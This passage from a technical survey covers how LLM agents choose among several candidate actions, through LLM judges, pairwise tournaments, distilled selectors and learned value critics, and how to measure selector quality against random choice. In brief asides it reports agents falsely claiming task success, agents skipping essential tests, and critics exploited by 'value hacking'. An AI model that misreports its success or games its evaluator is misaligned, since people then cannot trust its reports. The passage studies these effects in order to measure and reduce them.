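Here $v_g$ is one of the $G$ possible score tokens, $p(v_g)$ is its probability and $\phi(v_g)$ is its numerical value. Suppose two candidates each have a 60% probability of scoring 4, with the remaining 40% on 5 for the first and on 3 for the second. Their written scores would usually be the same, but their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6.

The full method uses a scale of 20 levels and averages over eight repeated judgements and three criteria: whether the work meets the specification, whether the output has the right format, and whether the logs are free of errors. Each prompt contains two options and asks for a score for each. The program rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1 and converts the difference into a preference:

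$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)}}$

The tournament then adds up these preferences instead of whole wins. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference between two scores gives a preference of only 0.73.

Kwok and colleagues tested the parts of the method with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, on pairs of terminal runs, one successful and one failed. The successful run got the higher score in 73.1% of pairs with one score token and in 77.5% with 20. Going from one judgement to 16 raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Each criterion alone gave an accuracy between 75.2% and 76.4%, and the three together gave 78.3%. Using expected scores also eliminated ties.

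They then used the method to choose among finished runs:

| Benchmark | Runs per task | Average run | Chosen run | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | One by each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The method closed 38% of the gap between an average run and a perfect choice on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. The gain on Terminal-Bench was three tasks out of 89. On SWE-bench Verified, the method scored 1.4 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models, which scored 76.8% alone. On MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated health records, the success rate rose from 70.2% to 73.3%.

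All these gains come from judging whole runs, where the judge can read what each command did, so the same scoring improvements may help less when choosing a single action.

### The three formats compared with one generator

Kang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the formats for single actions. Their generator was TMAX-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on synthetic terminal tasks. They ran it three times on each of 98 tasks from TerminalBench-Lite, which cover software engineering, data processing, security and scientific computing, for 294 runs per method. A run could take up to 64 steps. The generator proposed eight candidates at each step, except in the first row:

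| Selector | Format | Success | Selector's output tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one action proposed | | 50.00% | |
| None, first valid candidate executed | | 49.66% | |
| TMAX-9B | Listwise | 51.02% | 600 |
| TMAX-9B | Pointwise | 52.38% | 7,000 |
| TMAX-9B | Pairwise, with tournament | 54.76% | 125,700 |
| TMAX-9B, trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements | Pairwise, with tournament | 57.14% | |
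| GPT-5.6 Sol | Listwise | 68.03% | |

Executing the first valid candidate gave no improvement, so sampling more actions did not help without a way to compare them. Pairwise selection was the best format, but it succeeded in only 11 more runs out of 294 than listwise selection. Its gain over the plain agent was 4.76 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.68 to 10.20, so the true effect could be zero.

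Pairwise self-selection matched or beat the plain agent in all seven other combinations of model, harness and benchmark in Kang and colleagues' transfer tests, which makes a real benefit more likely. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, TMAX-9B's score rose from 21.72% to 27.34%. The score of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, rose from 50.94% to 56.18%. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the gain was just over one point.

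Pairwise selection produced about 200 times as many output tokens as listwise selection. Many of its calls can run in parallel, so the token total overstates the delay. If we count only the longest response in each parallel stage, pairwise selection made each run wait for about 26,600 additional tokens, compared with at most 1,300 for the other formats.

Replacing the selector had a much larger effect than changing the format. The two listwise selectors are 17 points apart. A builder who can afford one call to a strong model at each step should try that before an elaborate tournament with a weak one. Pairwise comparison is more attractive when the selector has to be a small model, for example because the data cannot leave the builder's machines.

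### Training a small selector on a stronger model's judgements

The 57.14% in the table comes from distillation, training a small model to reproduce a larger model's output. Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare pairs of candidates at states taken from 732 runs of TMAX-9B on 244 difficult tasks. This produced about 117,000 examples, each with reasoning, scores and a verdict. They trained a small set of extra weights for TMAX-9B on these examples and used them only when the model acted as selector, so the way it generated candidates did not change.

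The gain over the plain agent was 7.14 points, with an interval from 1.36 to 12.93. On 21 tasks held out of training, the selector's agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 59% to 75% on which of two candidates was better, and from 39% to 58% on which candidate was best in the set. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the trained selector scored 26.59%, slightly less than the untrained one.

Extra computation helped less than a better selector did. Generating five responses for each comparison lowered the trained selector's success from 57.14% to 53.40% and produced five times as much output. Judging by several explicit criteria, an idea from Kwok and colleagues, raised the untrained selector's success by a third of a percentage point and more than doubled its output. The improvements that Kwok and colleagues found for whole runs therefore did not clearly carry over to single actions. Kang and colleagues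 also tested selectors that return a verdict without reasoning. These used less computation and had mixed effects on success.

To find out what the small selector still got wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra review the cases where it disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol. Terra classified 3,328 of the selector's disagreements as clear failures before training and 1,810 after it. Of the failures that remained, 67.4% involved misjudging what a command does or whether it can run in the current environment. Failures of these two kinds fell by 37% with training, while all the others together fell by 58%. This suggests that predicting a command's effects is harder to teach than skills such as recognising repeated work. But the figures depend on Terra's opinion of the verdicts, because nobody ran the commands to check which verdict was right.

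Some of the errors are elementary. In one case, the trained selector rejected a C program partly because it contained `'a'+s1` rather than `s1+'a'`, although the two expressions mean the same thing. The server command described earlier cannot run as intended because it could kill itself before launching anything.

Another error may have come from the prompt. A 27-billion-parameter version of TMAX had to write a program that gives every group of aliases its alphabetically first name. The program already followed this rule, but the worked example in the task contradicted it. Two of the candidates would have investigated the conflict. The selector instead picked a rewrite that followed the example, and the rewrite failed the final test, which enforced the rule. In its reasoning, the selector criticised one investigation because it "only produces more observations". This closely matches the prompt's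 guidance to prefer actions that change the state over those "that only produce more observations". The guidance discourages endless inspection, but in this case it may also have discouraged an inspection that was necessary.

### Learned action values

The selectors described so far judge an action from what a language model already knows about commands. A selector can also learn from what happened after similar actions in the past. In reinforcement learning, the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its usual way of choosing actions, $\pi$. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, regardless of how long the task takes, $Q$ is the probability of success after that action. For example, if an agent would complete 60 out of 100 runs after inspecting a file and 30 out of 100 after repeating a failed command, the action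 values are 0.6 and 0.3.

An action's value depends partly on the agent taking it. A clever first move has a low value if the agent cannot carry out the second.

Because it is impractical to run a hundred continuations from every state, researchers train a model called a critic to estimate the value. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, did this for an agent that repairs software:

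1. They collected 6,500 software issues from 2,500 code repositories and had the agent attempt them. Each finished run earned 1 if it solved the issue and 0 if it didn't.
2. They trained the agent further on a selection of its successful runs, had it attempt the issues again and repeated the cycle. This produced 80,000 runs, including the failures.
3. They calculated a target value for every action in every run. In the simplest version, an action $j$ steps before the end of a successful run gets $\gamma^j$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1, and every action in a failed run gets 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action ten steps before a success gets 0.35.
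4. They replaced the layer of LLaMA-3.1-70B that predicts words with one that outputs a single number, and trained the model to predict the target from the history and the action.

These targets give 0 to every action in a failed run, even though many of them may be good. With enough runs, this partly averages out. The target can instead be the critic's own estimate at the next step, which varies less but passes on the critic's mistakes. TD(λ) mixes the two, from λ = 1 (only the outcome counts) to λ = 0 (only the next estimate counts). Zainullina and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.7. They also found that the discount factor $\gamma$ should be close to 1. With lower values, the agent tended to skip steps such as testing, which are essential but bring no immediate reward.

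With a trained critic, selection is straightforward. At each step, the agent draws K candidates, the critic estimates the value of each, and the program executes

$a^* = \arg\max_{a_k} Q(s, a_k), \quad k = 1, \dots, K$

In one-step lookahead, despite the name, the agent chooses an action without trying any of them first. In practice, this is pointwise selection in which each candidate gets a number instead of a written judgement.

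Zainullina and colleagues tested it with four candidates on 50 problems drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified, with ten repetitions. Success rose from 22.8% to 32.4% for the agent they had trained from Qwen2.5-72B, and from 22.0% to 29.2% for GPT-4o, although the critic's training data included no GPT-4o runs. In these tests the program restarted the agent if it crashed or ran out of space before submitting a solution. Without restarts, the gains were 10.6 points for the trained agent and 5.2 points for GPT-4o.

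Without restarts, the 70-billion-parameter critic raised the Qwen agent's success rate from 16.2% to 26.8%, while an 8-billion-parameter critic raised it to 21.0%. These agents were weak by current standards, and stronger ones may not be able to gain ten points. The agent that Zou and colleagues used in 2026 solved about 75% of the full benchmark without selection, and selection at each step added less than two points.

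Picking the highest of several estimates also tends to favor actions the critic overrates. If four actions are equally good and the critic makes a random error on each, it picks the one it overrates the most. Zainullina and colleagues call this value hacking and found signs of it with lookahead, when the critic gave higher values to runs that went on to fail. They suggest repeatedly retraining the critic on such runs. Their gains stopped at eight candidates, but they expect that a better critic would benefit from more.

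### A small critic for web agents

A critic can be much smaller than a large language model. In *Best-of-Q*, Biré, Santos and Yuan (2026) trained one with about 11 million parameters for agents that operate websites from screenshots. The generator proposes three actions in a single response. A separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, converts the task, the state and each proposed action into lists of numbers, from which the critic computes a value for that action. They trained only the critic, using about 300,000 steps from successful and failed runs.

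Their training method, implicit Q-learning, uses a second network to estimate $V(s)$, the value of being in state $s$. The target for an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, $r + \gamma V(s')$. The method pulls $V$ above the average, toward the values of the better actions in the data, by giving errors a weight of τ when an action's value is above $V$ and 1 − τ when it is below. For example, if the data contain two equally common actions in a state, with values 1 and 0, the average is 0.5, but τ = 0.8 gives $V = 0.8$. The critic can therefore learn that a state is promising even if many runs went wrong from there, without guessing the value of actions that are not in the data.

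Biré and colleagues tested the agents on 590 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites, and averaged the results over three runs:

| Generator | One action proposed | Random pick of three | Generator picks | GPT-4.1 picks | Critic picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 40.3% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1% | 58.3% | 73.5% | 73.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 72.1% | | | 88.8% |

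For the two stronger generators, picking one of three candidates at random was much worse than using a single proposal. The instruction to generate diverse candidates may have led the models to include actions they would not normally take, as in the experiment by Zou and colleagues. A selector has to make up this loss before it improves on a single proposal. The critic did so with every generator. It also did slightly better than GPT-4.1 as a selector and cost less to run, though with the 7B generator the difference in performance was within the margin of error.

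However, the critic had an advantage over GPT-4.1 because Biré and colleagues collected its training data on the same websites, and apparently the same tasks, that they used in the test. To test a critic on an unfamiliar site, they trained one on three other travel websites and used it on Google Flights. With this critic, the 7B agent's success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.7%, compared with 48.3% for a critic trained on Google Flights itself. Each figure is uncertain by about six points, but much of the benefit seems to carry over to similar tasks.

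The critic carried over less well to another generator. With a critic trained on the 72B model's runs, the 7B agent reached 45.6%, ten points less than with one trained on its own runs. This fits the definition of $Q$, which depends on how the agent acts afterwards. Anyone who replaces the generator will therefore probably need to train a new critic.

Biré and colleagues argue that poor proposals limit their agent more than poor selection does. Their evidence comes from one flight-booking task that the 7B agent always failed. They treated the actions from a successful GPT-4.1 run as correct and found that the 7B model failed to propose the correct action at about half of the steps. But when the correct action was among the three candidates, the critic picked it only 27% of the time, less than the 33% expected from a random pick. Other actions may have been equally good, and a task chosen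 because the agent always fails it isn't typical. Still, these figures suggest that selection was a serious problem too.

### Adding a choice among whole runs

Choosing at each step and choosing among whole runs can be combined. The agent makes several runs, selects every action within each, and a judge then picks the best run. Zainullina and colleagues used five runs and had the critic pick the one whose final action had the highest value. Kang and colleagues used three runs, the trained selector for actions, and the original TMAX model to compare the finished runs. Success rates were:

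| Generator | Plain agent | Choice at each step | Choice among whole runs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, trained further | 22.8% | 32.4% | 32.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 29.2% | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| TMAX-4B | 38.8% | 43.9% | 34.7% | 46.9% |
| TMAX-9B | 50.0% | 57.1% | 55.1% | 66.3% |
| TMAX-27B | 71.1% | 76.2% | 73.5% | 80.6% |

The combination did best with every generator, probably because better actions give the judge better runs to choose from, and the judge can still discard runs that went wrong. On the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark, Zainullina and colleagues reached 40.8% with eight candidates per step and 15 runs per task.

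The combination was also cost-effective. For TMAX-9B, Kang and colleagues estimate that choosing at each step costs about $0.21 per task and that using both methods costs $0.80. Choosing among seven plain runs cost more than the combination and reached only 59.2%. A cheaper alternative is to have the model summarise a finished run and start again with the summary. Combining this with choosing at each step reached 60.2% for about $0.40 per task.

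With TMAX-4B, choosing among whole runs lowered success. A random pick from three plain runs would solve 38 of the 98 tasks on average, but the runs the model picked solved only 34. Success also fell when the untrained 4B model had selected the actions within each run, from 41.5% for an average run to 39.8% for the picked runs. With the trained action selector, the picked runs were better than average, although the same judge picked them. These differences amount to a few tasks each, so chance may explain them. Still, they show that adding runs and a judge doesn't guarantee an improvement, and that a builder should check whether the judge does better than a random pick.

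## Measuring whether the selector picks well

An evaluator has to compare the selector's picks with random picks from the same candidate sets, because the selector's success rate alone doesn't show whether it helps. Suppose a selector picks an acceptable action 80% of the time. That is a great improvement on chance if one candidate in eight is acceptable, since a random pick would succeed 12.5% of the time. But if seven in eight are acceptable, a random pick would succeed 87.5% of the time, and the builder would do better to pick at random. The evaluator also needs a standard for which actions count as acceptable, which is harder to find.

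### Top-1 accuracy, recovery and within-state correlation

Suppose that in state $x$ each candidate $i$ has a true value $v_{x,i}$, such as the probability that the task succeeds after it, and that the selector gives it a score $q_{x,i}$. Top-1 accuracy is how often the selector picks the best candidate, with ties broken at random:

$\text{Top-1} = P\big(\arg\max_i q_{x,i} = \arg\max_i v_{x,i}\big)$

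Top-1 accuracy means little without K, because a random pick is right 1/K of the time, which is 25% with four candidates and 12.5% with eight. It also counts all misses equally, whether the pick was almost as good as the best candidate or far worse.

Recovery takes the size of the miss into account. It is the share of the gap between random choice and perfect choice that the selector closes:

$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\bar v_{\text{pick}} - \bar v_{\text{random}}}{\bar v_{\text{best}} - \bar v_{\text{random}}}$

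Each $\bar v$ is an average over all states. Recovery is 0% for a selector that does as well as chance, 100% for a perfect one, and negative for one that does worse than chance. States in which all the candidates are equally good add nothing to either difference, so they don't affect recovery.

Within-state correlation uses all the scores, including those of the candidates that lost. The evaluator subtracts each state's average score and average value, then correlates what remains:

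$r_{\text{within}} = \text{Corr}\big(q_{x,i} - \bar q_x,\; v_{x,i} - \bar v_x\big)$

The average value of a candidate set, $\bar v_x$, is also the expected value of a random pick from it, so the second term is how much better a candidate is than a random pick. A selector that scores at random has a correlation of zero. The correlation can't be computed for a listwise selector that returns only a letter, because there are no scores, but the other two measures still work.

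Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives an example with four candidates worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick is worth 0.7425 on average, so the gap between random and perfect choice is 0.1575:

| Selector's behaviour | Expected value | Top-1 accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best candidate | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
| Ties the best two, then picks one at random | 0.80 | 50% | 37% |
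| Ties all four, then picks one at random | 0.74 | 25% | 0% |
| Picks the second best | 0.70 | 0% | −27% |
| Picks the worst | 0.68 | 0% | −40% |

In this example, picking the second-best candidate is worse than picking at random, because a random pick finds the outstanding candidate a quarter of the time. If the best candidate were worth 0.71 instead of 0.90, picking the second best would give a recovery of 33%, but even a perfect selector would gain only 0.015 over chance. It therefore helps to report the gap between perfect and random selection along with the recovery percentage.

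### How a high correlation can hide poor choices

Evaluators often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference values across all states and candidates at once. This overall correlation can be high even if the judge makes the wrong choice every time, as in this invented example:

| State | Candidate | True value | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy | B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
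| Hard | C | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Hard | D | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The overall correlation is 0.96 because the judge distinguishes the easy state from the hard one. But the judge picks B over A and D over C, so its within-state correlation is −1 and its recovery is −100%. An agent never chooses between A and C, since they belong to different states.

Landesberg measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses: two from Llama-3.3-70B, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 scored each response separately, from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores that came with the data. Because these are chat responses, the exact figures may not apply to agents' actions.

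The overall correlation was 0.47, which a team might accept, but the correlation within prompts was only 0.27. Recovery was 21.0%, and top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, compared with 25% for a random pick. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores. These differences raise the overall correlation but don't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

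In an idealised case, within-state correlation and recovery are equal. Suppose values and scores both follow a standard normal distribution, with correlation $\rho$ and no ties. A candidate with score $q$ then has an expected value of $\rho q$, so the expected value of the top-scoring candidate is $\rho$ times the expected highest score. The expected highest score equals the expected highest value because scores and values have the same distribution, so recovery is $\rho$. GPT-5's recovery would be 27% in this case. Its actual recovery is lower, which Landesberg attributes to ties and other departures from the ideal case.

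Overall correlation is still of some use for comparing judges on the same data. When Landesberg tested five judges on 500 prompts, it ranked them in the same order as recovery did:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
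| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery also depends on the candidates. When Landesberg included a deliberately unhelpful response for each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though its judgement of the original responses had not changed. Testing a selector on sets with obviously bad candidates therefore overstates how well it separates similar ones. Repeated samples from a single model are the most like an agent's candidates. Landesberg tested such samples with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and found a recovery of 2.2%, but this pilot had only 24 prompts.

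### Ties

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. As a result, 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt had equal scores. For 99% of prompts, the top response tied with at least one other, so the final choice was partly random.

Breaking ties does not necessarily produce a good ranking. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per response reduced the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose by only three percentage points.

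Asking for a direct comparison helped much more. Landesberg compared GPT-5's separate scores for 7,000 pairs of responses with its verdicts when it saw both responses in a pair together. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were tied but the reference scores differed. GPT-5 gave a verdict on nearly all of these and was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so it could evidently detect differences that its separate scores did not show.

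The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones that pair a normal response with a deliberately unhelpful one, which raises recovery somewhat. Pairwise comparison also lost its advantage when the judge chose among four responses by comparing every pair. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% with pairwise comparison and 26.2% with separate scores. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% with pairwise comparison and 79.8% with separate scores. GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was only 21.0% in the main experiment, so these small tests are weak evidence of the true level of recovery. But they do give builders reason not to assume that a format that works for two candidates will work for four.

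### What counts as a right action

All these measures need a value or label for each candidate. Chat datasets often include human ratings, but for an agent's actions the evaluator usually has to choose among four imperfect standards.

The simplest is a single recorded action. Mind2Web, a benchmark of 2,000 web tasks, contains one sequence of human actions per task and counts every departure from it as an error. Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, examined the errors by hand for an agent that proposes actions for different sections of a page and then picks one. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, and the run covered 168 steps:

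| Type of "error" | Share |
|---|---|
| Reasonable alternative, such as opening the Nike page instead of the shoe category to buy Nike shoes | 39.2% |
| Different use or order of filters, such as size before colour | 11.4% |
| Faulty reasoning | 21.5% |
| Confusion between similar page elements | 20.3% |
| Suspected mistakes in the benchmark | 7.6% |

About half of the errors were therefore reasonable alternatives or harmless changes of order. The share of acceptable choices among the errors may be higher, because some confusions between page elements were harmless too. For example, Mind2Web may accept a click on a checkbox but reject a click on the link beside it that does the same thing.

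Scoring against a single recorded action can make a good selector look little better than random. In the earlier example of four OCaml commands, A, C and D were reasonable and B repeated a failed command. A selector that avoids B and otherwise chooses at random always picks a reasonable action, compared with 75% of the time for a random pick, so its recovery is 100%. If only D counts as correct, the same selector scores 33% against 25% for a random pick, and its recovery falls to 11%.

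The evaluator can instead list a set of acceptable actions. Röder and colleagues partly automated this by accepting an action if the recording contained it at a later step and the order didn't matter. This raised measured performance by up to 8.3%. But this method only finds recorded steps in a different order, so it would miss the Nike page if the recorded user never opened it.

Even questions meant to have one answer may have several. In *FINEVERIFY*, a study of web-search agents, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 200 questions from the benchmark BrowseComp-Plus and confirmed errors in ten. One question, about a player's former team, had three correct answers, but the benchmark listed only one. A list of acceptable actions also treats them all as equally good, although some may bring the agent much closer to finishing.

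Another standard, which needs no human labels, is agreement with a stronger model. Kang and colleagues used it for their small trained selector, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the reference, and they warn that it doesn't measure whether an action is correct. If the stronger model makes a mistake, a selector scores higher by copying it than by avoiding it. Disagreement may also be harmless when two candidates are equally good. Agreement fell from 68% in the first four turns to 54% in turns 17 to 32, which could mean that the small model gets worse as the history grows, or that later states offer more good options.

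Eventual task success, which the learned action values are based on, is the measure closest to what the builder wants. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a selector for a robot by labelling every action with the outcome of its whole run. As with the learned critics, this can mislabel individual actions.

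To get more reliable labels, the evaluator can copy the environment, execute each candidate and let the agent continue from there many times. Eight candidates with 20 continuations each require 160 partial runs for a single state. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from 20 continuations still has a standard error of 11 percentage points, too large to separate candidates of similar quality. The final test may also miss damage the agent causes along the way, such as deleting a file that the test doesn't check.

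### Selection accuracy and its denominator

The method that Zhao and colleagues propose, FineVerify, splits a question into requirements, searches for evidence that each candidate answer meets them, and picks the answer that meets the most. They define its selection accuracy as

$\text{SelAcc} = \frac{\text{questions where the selector picks a correct answer}}{\text{questions where at least one candidate is correct}}$

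Selection accuracy excludes questions without a correct candidate, since no selector could get them right. With GPT-5-mini and four candidates per question, FineVerify answered 53.0% of the questions in the benchmark xbench-DeepSearch correctly, but its selection accuracy was 80.3%. Dividing 53.0% by 80.3% shows that about 66% of the candidate sets contained a correct answer.

The 80.3% looks impressive next to the 45.0% that GPT-5-mini scores with a single attempt, but the two figures have different denominators. A random pick would also be right on about 45% of all questions, and all of those are among the 66% with a correct candidate. The random baseline for selection accuracy is therefore 45/66, or 68%. When each candidate is simply right or wrong, recovery is

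$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{SelAcc} - \text{SelAcc}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{SelAcc}_{\text{random}}}$

which gives 38% here. The same calculation for all four benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used with GPT-5-mini gives:

| Benchmark | All questions answered correctly | Sets with a correct answer | Selection accuracy | Random pick from those sets | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 60.5% | 61% | 99.2% | 81% | 96% |
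| DeepSearchQA | 77.0% | 87% | 89.0% | 82% | 41% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 53.0% | 66% | 80.3% | 68% | 38% |
| GAIA-Search | 81.3% | 91% | 89.7% | 84% | 33% |

The last two columns are estimates because they use the score from a single attempt instead of the average over the four candidates. Selection accuracy was nine points higher on GAIA-Search than on xbench-DeepSearch, but recovery was slightly lower. GAIA-Search is easier, so more of its sets contain mostly correct answers, and a random pick from those sets usually succeeds.

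Selection accuracy is also higher when the candidate sets are easier, so two selectors are comparable only if they choose from the same sets. These candidates are finished answers, but the definition works equally well for actions if the evaluator can label them.

### Random selection as a control

An evaluator can also run the agent with a selector that picks at random. If the generator draws the candidates independently, a randomly picked candidate has the same distribution as a single proposal, so the success rate should match that of the agent without a selector, apart from chance variation.

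Hsieh and colleagues ran this control with two candidates per decision and 600 attempts per method. The plain robot succeeded 78.8% of the time, random selection 77.5% and their trained selector 82.3%. With 600 attempts, a success rate near 80% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference between the plain robot and random selection could easily be due to chance. The trained selector's gain is larger but still modest.

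If random selection performs very differently from the plain agent, something other than the choice has changed. This happened when Biré and colleagues had the stronger models write three proposals in one response. Without the random-selection control, an evaluator would have underestimated the selector's contribution.

Bhandari and colleagues prove a result that explains why random choice is the right baseline. With $Q^\pi(s,a)$ again as the action value, let $V^\pi(s)$ be the average value of the generator's own proposals in state $s$. The best-of-K agent does at least as well as the plain agent if its picks $a^*$ satisfy

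$\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s,a^*) - V^\pi(s)\big] \ge 0$

If the candidates are independent, $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected value of picking one at random. The selector therefore has to match or beat random choice on average, but it can do worse in some states.

The average is over the states that the best-of-K agent visits, which may differ from those the plain agent visits. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, agents with a selector took 40% to 50% fewer turns, so their histories must have been quite different. A selector that does well on states from the plain agent's logs may do worse on the states its own choices lead to.

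Random picks can also show what a selector prefers. Bhandari and colleagues sorted actions into types and compared the selectors' picks with random draws from the same candidates. The selectors chose actions that edited files or ran tests more often than chance, and actions that only read files less often. This comparison needs no labels, but it doesn't show whether the preferred actions were better.

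### An evaluation procedure

A builder can combine these methods as follows:

1. **Fix the candidate sets.** Run the best-of-K agent on tasks that played no part in its design, and save the history and all K candidates at a sample of steps from different stages of the runs. Give every selector the same sets. Keep a count of duplicates, because if five of eight candidates are the same command, a random pick executes that command five times in eight.
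2. **Shuffle the order.** Show each set to the selector in several random orders and average the results, so that a preference for a certain position doesn't pass for good judgement.
3. **Label the candidates.** Have people who don't know the selector's pick mark every acceptable action, including ones they would not have chosen themselves. Where the environment allows it, execute some of the candidates to check the labels.
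4. **Compare with random and perfect choice.** The random baseline needs no simulation, since it is the average label in each set. Report coverage, selection accuracy with its random baseline, recovery and the share of ties. To estimate the uncertainty, resample whole tasks, as Bhandari and colleagues do, because steps from the same task are not independent.
5. **Run whole tasks.** Compare the plain agent, random selection and the selector on the same tasks, with several runs of each.

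The last step is needed because better choices on saved candidate sets may barely affect task success. When Kang and colleagues trained their selector, its agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol on the best candidate rose by 19 percentage points, but task success rose by only 2.4.

Testing whole runs can also reveal harm that tests of single choices miss. In *CANDID* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, sampling candidates at every step reduced task accuracy from 35.31% to 23.48%. The agents falsely reported success less often, but far more of their runs reached the step limit. Sampling only at steps where the agent was prone to fail raised accuracy to 38.80%.

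Selection also takes time. Bhandari and colleagues gave each run of their terminal agents eight hours. With Qwen3.6-35B as the generator, the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 2.0% without selection to 4.4% with eight candidates. Success still rose overall, but the delay could cancel the gain under a tighter limit. The whole-task test should therefore use the time limit the agent will have in practice.

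## What happens as the number of candidates grows

Adding candidates raises coverage, but it also gives the selector more bad actions to pick by mistake. Whether the agent benefits depends mainly on how well the selector can tell good actions from bad ones.

### Accuracy with two, three and four options

The web agent that Röder and colleagues studied divides each page into four or five sections. A model proposes an action or answers "None" for each section, and a final model call picks one of the proposals, so the number of options varies from step to step. On average across six models from 2024, the final call picked the correct action 73.1% of the time with two options, 66.9% with three and 56.0% with four.

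A random pick also gets worse as the list grows, and recovery corrects for this. The table gives each model's accuracy, with its recovery in brackets, assuming that exactly one option is correct:

| Model | Two options | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.2% (60%) | 75.4% (63%) | 60.1% (47%) |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% (50%) | 68.7% (53%) | 52.8% (37%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.9% (46%) | 58.4% (38%) | 53.9% (39%) |
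| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.2% (44%) | 66.5% (50%) | 59.0% (45%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69.4% (39%) | 68.7% (53%) | 58.9% (45%) |
| InternVL2 | 68.9% (38%) | 63.8% (46%) | 51.1% (35%) |
| Average | 73.1% (46%) | 66.9% (50%) | 56.0% (41%) |

Most of the decline disappears after this correction. Five of the six models did best with three options, and both Gemini models did slightly better with four than with two.

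Even the remaining decline may not be caused by the longer list, because the number of options was not randomly assigned. A step has four proposals when most sections of the page contain something plausible, and such steps may be harder regardless of how many options they have. A longer list is also more likely to include a reasonable alternative that the benchmark counts as an error. A cleaner test would randomly remove wrong options from sets of four and have the selector choose again.

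A change to the agent's prompt gives a somewhat better comparison because the tasks stay the same. In one version, Röder and colleagues gave the model a lettered list of the elements in each section and divided the page into five sections instead of four. The model answered "None" less often, and the average number of proposals rose from 2.5 to 3.9. Averaged over the six models, the correct action was among the proposals at 62% of steps, up from 53%. But the share of steps at which the agent chose the correct action rose only from 37.9% to 38.9%, because selection accuracy fell from about 71% to 63%.

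The longer lists reduced accuracy more for an agent without a selector. Always taking the first proposal was right at 31% of steps with the original prompt and 23% with the lettered lists.

### Why accuracy can fall while the actions improve

Selection accuracy counts only the sets that contain an acceptable action, and these become more common as K grows. In an invented example, 30% of the generator's proposals are acceptable. The selector approves 90% of the acceptable proposals and 20% of the others, then picks at random from those it approved, or from the whole set if it approved none.

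| K | Coverage | Selection accuracy | Agent executes an acceptable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 76% | 77% | 58% |
| 8 | 94% | 69% | 65% |
| Very large | 100% | 66% | 66% |

Selection accuracy falls from 88% with two candidates to 69% with eight, but the agent acts better with eight because coverage rises faster than selection accuracy falls. A builder who considered only selection accuracy would choose K = 2 and lose 20 percentage points.

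The table also shows a limit on accuracy. Of every 100 proposals, the selector approves 27 acceptable ones and 14 bad ones. It cannot distinguish between them, so at most 27 out of 41 picks, or 66%, are acceptable, however many candidates the generator draws. Only a better selector can raise this limit. If the selector approved 10% of the bad proposals instead of 20%, the limit would be 79%, and four candidates would do as well as eight do in the table.

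### How the expected gain grows

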